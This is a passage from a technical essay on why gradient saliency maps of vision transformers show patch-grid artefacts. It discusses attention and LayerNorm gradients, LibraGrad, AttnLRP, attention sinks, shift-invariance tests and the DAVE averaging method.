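| Attention weight a_j | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value v_j | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Factor through the value, a_j | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Factor through the key, a_j(v_j − o) | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

The second token's key factor is negative because its value lies below the current output, so attending to it more would lower the output. The three key factors sum to zero, as key factors always do, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

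Both factors contain a_j, so a token with a very small attention weight gets little gradient from this head unless its value is far from the output. However, a token with a larger weight does not always get a larger gradient. If q and d are both 1 and a change to a token raises its key and value equally, the two factors add up to 0.72, 0.06 and 0.22 for the three tokens. The third token has more than three times the gradient of the second, although it has a third of the attention weight.

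When attention is sharply focused, almost no gradient flows through the keys. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the same values, the output is 1, and the key factors are 0, −0.01 and 0.01. Nearly all the gradient then goes to the first token through its value.

The derivatives in patch p are Eᵀ g_p, so a factor that multiplies the whole token gradient g_p multiplies all of them equally. Attention can therefore brighten or dim an entire patch in the saliency map, and the change in brightness falls exactly on the patch boundary.

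Attention may also help to explain the repeated textures. In the last block of ViT-B/16, only the class token's output matters, so u and q come from the class token and are the same for every patch. Within one head, the gradients that reach the patches through their values all point in one direction, and those that reach them through their keys all point in another. The twelve heads therefore give at most 24 directions in a 768-dimensional space. LayerNorm then alters these directions slightly, and differently for each token. The other eleven blocks alter them much more, so the token gradients at the embedding can point in many other directions. Still, the patch gradients start the backward pass as combinations of nearly the same few directions, which is one of the conditions for a texture to recur.

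The eleven blocks before the last also make it hard to predict brightness from an attention map. In each of them, a patch token receives gradient through the residual connection, whatever its attention weight, and from all 197 tokens that attend to it, including itself, in each of twelve heads. The gradient at the embedding is therefore a sum over a huge number of paths, and the class token's attention in the last block describes only their first step.

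LayerNorm also makes patches differ in brightness, even when attention is perfectly even. It divides a token's values by their standard deviation s, so its derivative is proportional to 1/s. If two tokens have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and the same gradient reaches their normalised versions, the gradient passed back to the first token is four times as strong as the gradient passed back to the second.

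### Completeness and how transformers lose it

None of this makes the gradient wrong. The charge of distortion comes from comparing it with what an attribution should do. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, start from the requirement that the contributions add up to the output. A network also contains learned constants, called biases, so they count these along with the inputs:

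f(x) = Σ x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_k ∂f/∂b_k

They call a function that satisfies this equation FullGrad-complete, after FullGrad, an earlier method that computes both sums. For example, y = 3x + 2 satisfies it. At x = 1 the output is 5. The input times its gradient contributes 1 × 3, and the bias times its gradient contributes 2 × 1.

Classical convolutional networks satisfy completeness too. They use ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off, and a small enough change to the image doesn't switch any of them, except at borderline points. Convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation, as used after training, are linear functions plus a constant. Near any one image, the whole network is therefore also a linear function plus a constant, like 3x + 2 with more numbers. Mehri and colleagues prove that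 chaining complete functions, or adding them as residual connections do, gives another complete function.

Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the image, and the input×gradient contributions for a product don't add up to its output. If y = x², the derivative is 2x, so input×gradient gives 2x², twice the output. The same happens for any product of two complete functions, because the product rule has a term for each factor, and each term accounts for the whole output. For any quotient of two complete functions, the contributions sum to zero. For example, y = 3x/x always equals 3, so its derivative is zero and x gets no contribution.

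LayerNorm contains a division. Doubling every number in a token doubles its mean and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Since stretching the token has no effect, the LayerNorm derivative J multiplied by the token x must be zero. In practice it is only almost zero, because LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With s now standing for √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance, and μ for the mean,

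(J x)_i = (x_i − μ) ε/s³

which tends to zero with ε. Input×gradient at the input of a LayerNorm therefore assigns the token a total contribution of about zero through that layer, even if everything the layer passes on comes from the token.

Integrated gradients should avoid this problem because it is complete by construction, but approximating it with a fixed number of evenly spaced steps introduces an error. Along a straight line from zero to the token, LayerNorm's output changes almost entirely within a tiny stretch near zero, which the steps miss. Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps on seven large transformers, and the summed contributions differed from the class score by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for input×gradient.

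Attention multiplies the values by weights that depend on the keys and the query, so the contributions found by multiplying each input by its gradient need not add up to the output. In the example above, keys of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 with a query of 1 produce the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The values contribute 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, which is already the whole output. The keys contribute 0.12 × 1.79 − 0.24 × 1.10, or about −0.05, and the query contributes the same. The contributions therefore total about 0.70, while the output is 0.80.

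These results count against input×gradient as an attribution, but not against the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity. The gradient correctly reflects that raising x by 1% raises x² by about 2%, and that stretching a token leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged. Completeness is also a weak requirement, because it constrains only the total, so a map that gave the whole class score to one corner pixel would satisfy it. Mehri and colleagues suggest that completeness explains why gradient methods worked well on convolutional networks, but researchers invented SmoothGrad for those networks because their gradient maps were noisy.

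### The repair and its tests

LibraGrad restores completeness by treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, so the predictions don't change.

- In attention, the weights are constants, so gradient flows only through the values.
- In GELU and similar functions, which amount to x multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, the gate is a constant.
- In LayerNorm, the standard deviation is a constant, while the subtraction of the mean keeps its derivative.

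Some newer transformers multiply two parallel branches of a layer together. LibraGrad halves the gradient to each of these branches, which corrects the double count without discarding either branch.

With the weights, gates and normalisers fixed, each layer becomes a linear map plus a constant. Wróbel and colleagues call this linear map the layer's effective transformation. They use the term "operator variation" for the part of the derivative that the repair discards. In the worked example, the effective transformation is the three weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the operator variation is the part of the derivative that comes through the key and query routes.

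The repair will probably not remove the patch grid. Patches will still differ in brightness, because the value route still carries a_j and LayerNorm still divides by s. The pixel derivatives still come from multiplying a token gradient by Eᵀ. In the last block, closing the key route reduces the 24 directions to 12, which would, if anything, make a repeated texture more likely. DAVE begins with a similar repair, and Wróbel and colleagues show examples in which a grid remains after it.

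Mehri and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether the repair gives better attributions, but they did not measure the grid. The test removes the patches with the highest attribution scores first and records how quickly the model's accuracy falls, counting the model's original prediction as correct. The result is 100 minus the area under the accuracy curve, so a higher number means a better ranking of the patches. They tested a ViT-B on 1,000 images from each of four datasets: ImageNet, the harder ImageNet-Hard, bone X-rays and photographs of pets. They also tested seven other models on ImageNet.

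| Method | ViT-B, four datasets | Seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Input×gradient | 37.0 | 30.7 |
| Input×gradient, repaired | 38.1 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 40.6 |
| FullGrad+, repaired | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| AttnLRP | 40.6 | 44.9 |

FullGrad+ computes input×gradient at the input of every layer and adds up the results, along with the contributions of the biases. The repair raises its score on the ViT-B by 14.7 points. Input×gradient at the first layer, which is the closest of these methods to a gradient saliency map, gains only 1.1 points, and on the X-rays its score falls from 25.5 to 21.6.

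Holding the attention weights and normalisers fixed improves the first-layer map only slightly on the ViT-B, which suggests that the map needs more than this repair. The small gain does not generalise to the other seven models, which improve by 14.4 points on average. EVA2-S raises that average by going from 32.3 to 64.1, but the other six still gain about 11.5 points on average. In both columns, however, repaired input×gradient remains about 20 points or more behind repaired FullGrad+, though both use the same repaired backward pass. The difference must come from the biases or from the layers at which the map starts, and when Mehri and colleagues left out the biases on EVA2-S, the score barely changed.

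Mehri and colleagues also removed the parts of the repair one at a time on EVA2-S, where repaired FullGrad+ scores 71.7 and the ordinary version 48.0. Leaving out the GELU-type repair made almost no difference (71.6), and leaving out the attention repair lowered the score by 6.5 points, to 65.2. Without the LayerNorm repair the score dropped to 49.9, hardly better than with no repair. They conclude that LayerNorm matters most. However, leaving out both the LayerNorm and the attention repair gave 61.2, better than leaving out LayerNorm alone. The effects evidently depend on one another, so the drop to 49.9 doesn't measure how much LayerNorm distorts an ordinary gradient. Part of the large improvement on EVA2-S also comes from repairing the multiplication of two branches in its layers, which ordinary vision transformers such as ViT-B don't have.

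### Leaving out the first layers

Earlier the same year, *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) examined which layer a map should start from. It used DecompX, which follows each token's contribution forwards through the network instead of taking gradients. Maps that started from the first layer were noisy, and starting later made them much better. The best starting layer was hard to choose in advance, so Mehri and colleagues added up the maps from every starting layer, a technique they call PLUS. They then dropped the early layers from the sum one by one and found two good starting points, the first layer and the middle one. SkipPLUS starts from the middle, so for a network with twelve blocks it adds the maps that start at the last six.

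The tests covered three models: a ViT-B with 8-pixel patches, a larger model called EVA with 14-pixel patches, and a ViT-B trained on bone X-rays. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat every other method except on some of the EVA tests, where it was close to the best. SkipPLUS also improved older methods. For both the plain gradient and input×gradient, the version chosen as best starts from the middle layer.

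DecompX takes no gradient through the softmax, yet it was also noisy when it started from the first layers, so gradient distortion is unlikely to be the whole problem with first-layer maps. Small errors or cancelling terms may build up over many blocks, whether the method works forwards or backwards. Later layers may also undo many of the contributions in the early layers, so that tracing them gives large positive and negative amounts that mean little separately.

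Starting at the middle of the network loses pixel-level detail. A map taken at the tokens of the seventh block has only one number per patch and leaves out the patch embedding. The tokens there have also exchanged information through six attention layers, so the number for a patch no longer refers only to the pixels underneath it. The deletion tests can't detect the loss of detail because they remove whole patches, so a method that placed every highlight at the wrong end of its patch would get the same score.

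### How AttnLRP differs

AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also changes the backward pass, propagating relevance instead of a gradient. Its rules for LayerNorm and GELU have the same effect as holding the normaliser and the gate constant. Where attention multiplies the weights by the values, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each, while LibraGrad gives all of it to the values. The weights' half then passes through the softmax to the queries and keys, using a linear approximation to the softmax at its current input.

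In the worked example, the values receive 0.4 of the 0.8 output, with 0.3 going to the first token, none to the second and 0.1 to the third. The attention weights receive the other 0.4, but only about −0.02 remains after the softmax. The rest goes to the constant term in the linear approximation, which doesn't belong to any token. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also use a rule at linear layers that favours positive contributions, to reduce the noise from large terms of opposite sign.

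This scheme can credit a patch for directing attention somewhere useful even if the patch's own value adds little, which LibraGrad can't do because it treats the attention weights as constants. However, the scheme's relevance no longer adds up to the class score. On the seven models, Mehri and colleagues found that AttnLRP's total differed from that score by 13.6 on average, compared with 0.0 for repaired FullGrad. The difference ranged from 2.2 on EVA2-S to 38.2 on BEiT2-L.

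The deletion scores don't settle whether AttnLRP or repaired input×gradient gives the better first-layer map. AttnLRP leads by 2.5 points on the ViT-B and trails by 0.2 on the other seven models. The gap varies by model, with AttnLRP ahead by 62.2 to 51.1 on SigLIP-L and behind by 21.8 to 36.4 on FlexiViT-L. Both methods score well below repaired FullGrad+, which adds up maps from every layer.

### Isolated bright patches

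An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens despite containing little information relevant to them. The softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the output.

The equations show how such a token could stand out in a gradient map. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch with value 0, and 0.1 to a patch with value 1. The first patch contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0 to the output, but a small change in its value would be multiplied by 0.9 in the output. The patch would therefore look very bright in a sensitivity map even though its attribution is zero. In a full network, the gradients from all the tokens that attend to the patch also add up.

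Chen and colleagues measured this accumulation in language models, where the sink is usually the first token of the text. At the normalised input to the attention layers, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink, and found it in four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller ones they trained themselves. Most of the excess gradient came through the values, and a smaller part came through the keys.

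But this concentration didn't carry through to the rest of the network. Sink tokens in these models also have very large activations, and the normalisation layer divides by the size of the token in the backward pass as well as the forward pass, so the strongest gradients shrank the most. After the residual connection, the size of the first token's gradient had changed little in most layers.

Chen and colleagues think the large activations develop because they keep the gradient under control during training. To test this, they changed how gradients flow through the values, weakening those that reach tokens with small values. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the gradient at the sink fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The large activations shrank substantially, but the attention sinks remained. A control that altered only the backward pass had a similar effect, which makes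 the gradient a likely cause. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) gives a related account of gated attention, in which a learned factor scales down the output of each head. The gate weakens the gradient that reaches the sink's value, even if the attention weights stay the same.

The better-known evidence in vision transformers concerns features (the activations of the forward pass). The main example is the patch tokens with abnormally large norms, or vector lengths, that *Vision Transformers Need Registers* found in DINOv2. For the 40-layer version of that model, the cut-off for an abnormal norm was 150, according to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025). The proposed fix was to add registers, which are extra learned tokens that, like the class token, belong to no patch. The large norms then moved to the registers, and the attention maps became smoother.

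*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated these experiments on more models and found that large norms and high attention don't always occur together. In DINOv2-L, one patch dominated the attention map without having an unusual norm. Large norms also occurred in small models such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, although the original paper had associated them with large models. The replication did confirm the original finding that patches with unusually large norms tend to lie in areas with little information. In the largest DINOv2 model, they were about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to do so.

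*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that the large norms appear after the fully connected layers, followed by the attention sinks, and that fewer than ten neurons respond strongly at the outlier patches. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), the content of these patches and its relation to what registers do are still poorly understood.

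None of these measurements shows that an outlier patch is bright in a gradient saliency map. The language-model results do concern gradients, but they don't transfer directly to vision transformers. In a language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, and the training loss sends gradients back from every position. A vision transformer has no such restriction on attention, and a saliency map starts from one class score, read from the class token. The two effects that Chen and colleagues found also oppose each other, since a sink gathers gradient while a large norm reduces it. A patch with high attention and an ordinary norm, like the one in DINOv2-L, would have only the first effect, so it is a better candidate for a bright square than the more widely studied high-norm patches.

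The choice of derivative also matters. LeGrad uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights, which for token j is u·v_j. If the sinks in vision transformers have small value vectors, as they do in language models, this quantity is small at the sinks, where the gradient through the value is large. That would fit Wróbel and colleagues' description of LeGrad as filtering out such artefacts.

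*Norm or Direction?* (2026) compared token norms with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based map, in VMamba, a network that processes patches in sequence without attention. The high-norm tokens often lay in the background, while Grad-CAM highlighted the object. In MambaOut, a related network, the high-norm tokens and the Grad-CAM highlights coincided. VMamba's norms form a smooth spread without a separate group of outliers, so its high-norm background tokens may have a different origin from those in vision transformers. The result is still a reason not to assume that a large norm means a large gradient.

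Registers offer a direct way to test whether attention sinks cause the isolated bright squares in a vision transformer's gradient map. A register's starting content is the same for every image, so any gradient that ends up at its input never reaches a pixel. If sinks are the cause, the squares should fade when registers become the sinks. DINOv2 is available with and without registers, each version with its own classifier, so their gradient maps can be compared. However, the two versions were trained separately and may differ in other ways. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* offers a tighter control by editing a few neurons in an already trained model to move the outliers out of the patches.

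### Position embeddings and grids in feature maps

*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang et al., 2024) gives another explanation for grid-like patterns, attributing them to the position embeddings. It treats a vision transformer's output as a part that depends on the image's content plus a part that depends on position. Removing the position-dependent part gives cleaner feature maps.

This claim is about features, where "grid" instead refers to a pattern across the 14×14 lattice of tokens. A feature map has one vector per patch, so it can't include any texture inside a patch.

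Position embeddings could still affect the gradient. They drop out of the last step of the backward pass, but they influence the attention weights and the standard deviations in LayerNorm, which in turn affect the size and direction of each token gradient. If this influence is strong, some positions in the patch grid should be brighter than others in every image's saliency map. Averaging each patch's brightness over many images would reveal this, provided the set includes shifted copies of the images. Without them, the average would mostly show where the subject tends to be.

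## The view that the grid shows a real sensitivity of the model

The patch embedding and the attention layers explain how a grid appears in the gradient, but neither explanation implies that the derivative is wrong. The grid may accurately show how the network responds to its input. If so, it looks wrong only because people expect a network to treat neighbouring pixels alike.

Anyone who has the model can check this without computing a gradient, by brightening the pixels on either side of any patch border one at a time and comparing the changes in the score. In the four-pixel example, the derivatives on either side of the border were 0.3 and 0.06. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 therefore raises the score by about 0.003, and brightening its neighbour by the same amount raises it by about 0.0006, even if both pixels show the same blue sky. If the responses really differ fivefold, the step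 in the map is correct.

The network also has no obvious reason to respond equally, because ordinary training penalises wrong labels, not uneven sensitivity.

### Attacks on a single patch

The grid might still not matter for changes larger than a hundredth of a pixel's range. Jindong Gu, Volker Tresp and Yao Qin tested much larger changes in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, an early study from 2021. They compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, with a ResNet-50 that they trained in exactly the same way. In each image they replaced one patch with noise, then adjusted the noise step by step to make the network misclassify the image.

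This attack caused DeiT-small to misclassify 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 to misclassify 30.6%, counting only images that both networks had classified correctly beforehand. When the noisy square could be anywhere, usually overlapping several patches, the rate for DeiT-small fell to 47.9%. The square was the same size in both cases, so the transformer is more vulnerable to a change that lines up with its grid.

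Gu and colleagues also took finished attacks and moved them sideways without adjusting the noise again. The table gives the percentage of images on which the moved attack still worked.

| Distance moved | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.27 | 2.54 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 pixels | 8.43 | 29.15 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 32 pixels | 4.26 | 18.19 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

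On DeiT-small, an attack shifted by a whole patch (16 pixels) worked about 31 times as often as one shifted by a single pixel. This large recovery at 16 pixels is specific to transformers. The one-pixel shift also made the attack fail on the ResNets, where finely tuned noise stops matching the filters too. The ResNets recovered slightly at 16 pixels, perhaps because their strides multiply to 32 pixels, but their success rates are too low to support a firm conclusion.

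On DeiT-small, the attacked patch held 1.98% of the total gradient for the correct class, about four times its 0.51% share of the image's area. On ResNet-50 it held 0.42%. The brightest pixel of the map fell inside the attacked patch 8.3% of the time on DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time on ResNet-50. So a bright patch in a transformer's map can mark a patch that has a real effect on the prediction. The comparison between the networks is less reliable, because the attack succeeded more often on DeiT-small and the attack itself followed gradients to create its noise.

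No such comparison exists for patches damaged by ordinary corruptions such as blur. Gu and colleagues judged the gradients too noisy to use there, so they switched to attention maps for DeiT and feature maps for ResNet.

MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches but has no attention layers. The attack fooled it on 31.36% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Without attention layers that can concentrate on a single patch, cutting the image into patches evidently doesn't give that patch as much influence as it has in a vision transformer.

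### Effective receptive fields

An effective receptive field is a map of the pixels that influence one unit in a network, averaged over many images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, computed these maps for ViT-B with patches of 32, 16 and 8 pixels. They took the final token of the central patch, averaged its 768 numbers, and differentiated that average with respect to every pixel. They then averaged the derivatives over the colour channels, set negative values to zero, and averaged over a large set of images.

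In all three models, the central patch stood out as a bright block, and the rest of the image contributed much less. ResNet maps instead faded smoothly from the centre, roughly like a bell curve. Swin and XCiT, two transformers with modules that exchange information between neighbouring patches, had wider fields than ViT-B.

The block pattern follows the patch size and remains after averaging over many images, so it must come from the network rather than from any photograph. Patches near the central one also contributed more than distant ones, but when Kim and colleagues replaced the trained position embeddings with random numbers, near and far patches contributed about equally. Position embeddings can therefore change how sensitivity spreads over the patches.

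The result supports a grid in a saliency map less strongly than it may appear to. Each patch token receives the content of its own image patch directly through the residual connections, so a block at that patch is unsurprising. The class score comes from the class token, which has no patch of its own, so this reason to expect a block does not apply. The evidence is also visual and includes no measurement of how sharp the block's edges are.

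Averaging the 768 numbers creates another problem. The final LayerNorm makes them average zero before it applies its learned scales and shifts, so the average that Kim and colleagues differentiated depends on the image only because the scales differ from one another. In an untrained network the scales normally all equal 1, which makes the average constant and its true gradient zero. Their maps of untrained models may therefore contain little besides rounding error. Their maps of trained models don't have this problem, although they describe one rather arbitrary mixture of the token's numbers.

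### Moving the grid under the photograph

If the network is sensitive to where the grid cuts the image, shifting the image by less than a patch should change the output. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* by training two sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet and shifting each test image by up to 15 pixels. The smaller model, ViT-S, gave the original and shifted images the same label 86.61% of the time, compared with 85.60% for ViT-B.

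About one label in seven therefore changed, but the average accuracy of ViT-S fell only from 75.52% to 74.98%, because some shifts corrected wrong predictions while others made correct ones wrong. In a test on 2,000 images, Ding and colleagues instead picked the most harmful of 30 shifts for each image, and its accuracy fell to 53.80%.

They then redesigned the model to compare the possible positions of the grid, choose one by a fixed rule that depends on the pixel values, and move the image to match, so that the cuts always fall at the same places on the content. With a convolution in place of the position embeddings, the labels agreed 100% of the time. This guarantee applies to shifts in which pixels pushed off one side re-enter on the other. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figure for four other transformers,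 including Swin. Both redesigns changed the position encoding as well as how the image is cut, so they don't show how much of the original instability came from the grid alone.

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) treats the position of the grid as a variable called the phase. For patches of width P, the phase is a pair of offsets (d_x, d_y), each between 0 and P − 1. Ercan's networks make a prediction at every location, such as whether a pixel is road or pavement. For each of four phases half a patch apart, the method shifts the image, runs the unchanged network, and moves the prediction back into place. It then averages the four predictions.

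On ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes, averaging a DINOv2 model's predictions over grid phases raised its score from 43.77 to 45.16, where the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale of 0 to 100. In a depth-estimation test, averaging reduced the error from 0.6506 to 0.6277. Averaging would have changed nothing if the predictions had been the same at every phase, so they must depend on where the grid lies. The effect also seems somewhat stronger near object edges. For a DINOv2 model tested on street scenes, the score rose from 45.83 to 47.27 overall, and from 24.45 to 26.42 when measured only on pixels close to an edge.

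However, averaging several predictions often improves the result, whatever makes them differ. In Ercan's comparison, four random shifts smaller than a patch raised the score on the street scenes from 52.90 to 53.00, while the four regular phases raised it to 53.53. Random shifts also move the grid relative to the photograph, so this comparison only tests how to space the phases. Shifts by whole patches would be a better control because they don't change where the photograph is cut. The experiments also don't cover image classification or gradient maps, so they show that the grid affects a transformer's outputs but not that it accounts for the squares in a saliency map.

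### A shift test for gradient maps

The same manipulation can separate the parts of a saliency map that belong to the photograph from those that belong to the grid. The test cuts a series of windows, each displaced by 0 to 15 pixels, from an image larger than the network's input. This avoids black borders, which would add edges. Each window gets its own gradient map, always for the same class. Averaging the maps without realigning them keeps whatever is fixed to the input frame. To keep whatever is fixed to the object instead, the maps are shifted back into alignment before averaging.

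In a small example, patches are four pixels wide and the grid adds 0, 1, 1, 0 to every patch. The object adds 2 at a single pixel.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift of 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average as they stand | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
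| Average after shifting back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the strip continues past its right-hand end. Averaging the maps after shifting them back turns the grid into a flat background of 0.5 and leaves the object's pixel higher than the background by 2. Averaging them without shifting them back keeps the grid and spreads the object across four pixels.

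A real map won't split this neatly, because the network's response to an eye, for example, may depend on whether a patch border runs through it. With all 256 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift, one can measure how much of the variation in brightness depends only on the pixel of the photograph, how much only on the position within the patch, and how much on the combination of the two.

Shifting the image by exactly 16 pixels is a useful control, because only the position embeddings and the image border can then change the map. If the maps agree well after a 16-pixel shift but badly after an 8-pixel shift, the position of the patch boundaries is responsible. The control is needed because position embeddings are also fixed to the frame, so an 8-pixel shift alone can't separate their effect from that of the boundaries.

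*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) measures this kind of agreement by the cosine similarity between the map of the shifted image and the shifted map of the original, averaged over all the shifts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. If the maps show absolute values, two unrelated maps whose derivatives follow a bell curve centred on zero would still score about 0.64, because absolute values are never negative. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the score solves this.

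Crabbé and van der Schaar define their score only for models whose predictions don't change under the shift. Ordinary vision transformers don't meet that condition, as the labels in Ding and colleagues' experiment show. When the class score for "sheep" changes after a shift of three pixels, an accurate sensitivity map may well have to change too. The test should therefore record the class score at each shift. The clearest cases are images on which that score hardly changes, although even equal scores don't guarantee equal derivatives.

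The closest published measurement is on Swin-T, a small version of Swin. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) shifted images by multiples of Swin's attention window and compared the pixel rankings before and after. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a gradient map scored between 0.41 and 0.61. The paper's own method, which passes relevance backwards and treats attention weights as constants, scored about 0.90.

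These figures don't measure the effect of the patch grid, because a window in Swin is seven patches of 4 pixels, and a shift of 28 pixels moves each patch's contents intact into another patch. The disagreement must arise deeper in the network, and Nishankar and colleagues point out that windows seven tokens wide don't line up with Swin's merging of tokens in pairs. Their own maps become less steady as the network's internal values drift further, which they take as a sign that their method reflects the model and not the image. But the gradient map may also reflect the model, because it includes the effect of changing attention weights, which their method leaves out, and those weights may really respond differently after the shift.

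### How a true derivative can be a poor explanation

Wróbel and colleagues accept that grid-like patterns contribute to a transformer's behaviour, but object that the patterns change little from image to image, which limits their use in explaining any one prediction. If photographs of a sheep and a lorry produce the same grid, the grid doesn't help explain why the network classified one as a sheep.

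Wróbel and colleagues' objection that a pattern shared by every image is uninformative is a good one against treating the grid as attribution, but not against treating it as sensitivity. For example, suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. By their standard the whole gradient map would be uninformative, even though it describes the classifier completely. Explaining a single score requires the contributions, weight times pixel value, which do differ between images.

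Ordinary changes to a photograph also rarely resemble the changes that a gradient map describes. The map shows the effect of changing each pixel separately, while a passing cloud darkens thousands of pixels together. The effect of such a change is the sum of the signed derivatives over the whole area, so a fine texture of positive and negative values may largely cancel. An attacker can choose the sign of the change at every pixel so that the effects add up instead.

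The experiments by Gu and colleagues fit this distinction. When they damaged 96 of the 196 patches with ordinary corruptions such as noise or blur, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. But DeiT-small was twice as vulnerable as ResNet-50 to a single patch of adversarial noise. The attack worked about equally well at every patch position on DeiT, even on images chosen because the object was in the centre, so this sensitivity can be real without indicating where the object is.

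The grid may also belong in an attribution map, which records how much each pixel contributed to the score. Suppose the weights alternate between 3 and −2 across an even grey area where every pixel has the value 1. Each pair of neighbouring pixels then contributes 3 − 2 = 1 to the score. A smooth map with 0.5 at every pixel has the same total and is much easier to read, but it no longer shows what each pixel contributed. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants to know about single pixels or regions.

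Whether "artefact" is the right word depends on what the map is for. The word clearly suits the square blocks in Grad-CAM maps of Swin, which Nishankar and colleagues call a resolution artefact in their benchmark, because enlarging the map differently would change the blocks without changing the network. The grid in a plain gradient map, however, comes from the network itself. Wróbel and colleagues accurately call such patterns "architecture-induced", but the architecture is part of the model that the map is supposed to describe.

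An engineer who wants to know why a label flips when the camera moves by three pixels has a reason to keep the grid. For a small enough movement, the change in the score is the sum over all pixels of each pixel's signed derivative times the change in its value, so removing the grid from the derivatives could make that sum wrong.

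## Averaging over small shifts to recover a pixel map

Someone who only wants to know where in a photograph the evidence for "sheep" lies doesn't need the patch grid. DAVE tries to remove it and produce a map with a separate value for every pixel. It runs the network on many slightly shifted copies of the image, moves each resulting map back into place, and averages them. Wróbel and colleagues released the method in February 2026 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

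In slides for a talk, Wróbel and colleagues assume that when the image shifts, the attribution moves with it but artefacts of the architecture stay in place. They also assume that any remaining noise varies much more rapidly than the attribution, so local averaging removes the noise first. If this is right, the gradient already contains a pixel-level attribution, and the problem is to separate it from the clutter. They call this a working hypothesis about well-trained models.

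### Two parts of a layer's derivative

Wróbel and colleagues write every layer of a vision transformer in the form

F(X) = L(X) X + B

where X holds the tokens, B is a constant, and L(X) is the effective transformation, which depends on X through the attention weights, gates and normalisers. By the product rule, the derivative of F is L(X) plus the operator variation, which is the change in L(X) when X changes, applied to X.

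GELU's gate Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −1 the gate is 0.16, so the effective transformation is 0.16. The operator variation is −0.24, and the full derivative is their sum, −0.08. The full derivative and the effective transformation have opposite signs here, so maps of the two would show this unit's effect in opposite directions.

DAVE drops the operator variation because it can be large and erratic even when the layer does something simple. For example, the operator L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(100x) always stays within 1% of 1, so the layer's output is almost exactly x. But its operator variation is x cos(100x), which near x = 2 swings between about −2 and 2 whenever x changes by 0.03. The full derivative therefore ranges from about −1 to 3, while the effective transformation barely changes. Wróbel and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a different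 toy function. Neither example shows that a trained transformer behaves this way.

Multiplying the layers' effective transformations together gives a single transformation for the whole network. Since the class score is a single number, this transformation has one weight for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image. The fix is nearly the same as LibraGrad's, and it leaves the patch embedding unchanged, so the grid should remain.

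### The algorithm

DAVE therefore adds two kinds of averaging, one over movements of the image and one over random noise. A single loop does both:

1. Mix random noise into the photograph.
2. Flip the result left to right with probability one half, rotate it by a random angle of up to 20 degrees either way, and shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height. Pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.
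3. Run the network forwards, passing each layer two identical copies of its input. One copy sets the attention weights, gates and normalisers, and the layer then applies them to the other.
4. Run the network backwards from the class score, blocking all gradients through the copy that set the operators. This yields the effective transformation for the moved, noisy image.
5. Undo the shift, rotation and flip, so that every weight returns to the pixel it belongs to.
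6. Repeat 50 times, average the weights, and multiply each average by the value of that pixel in the original photograph.

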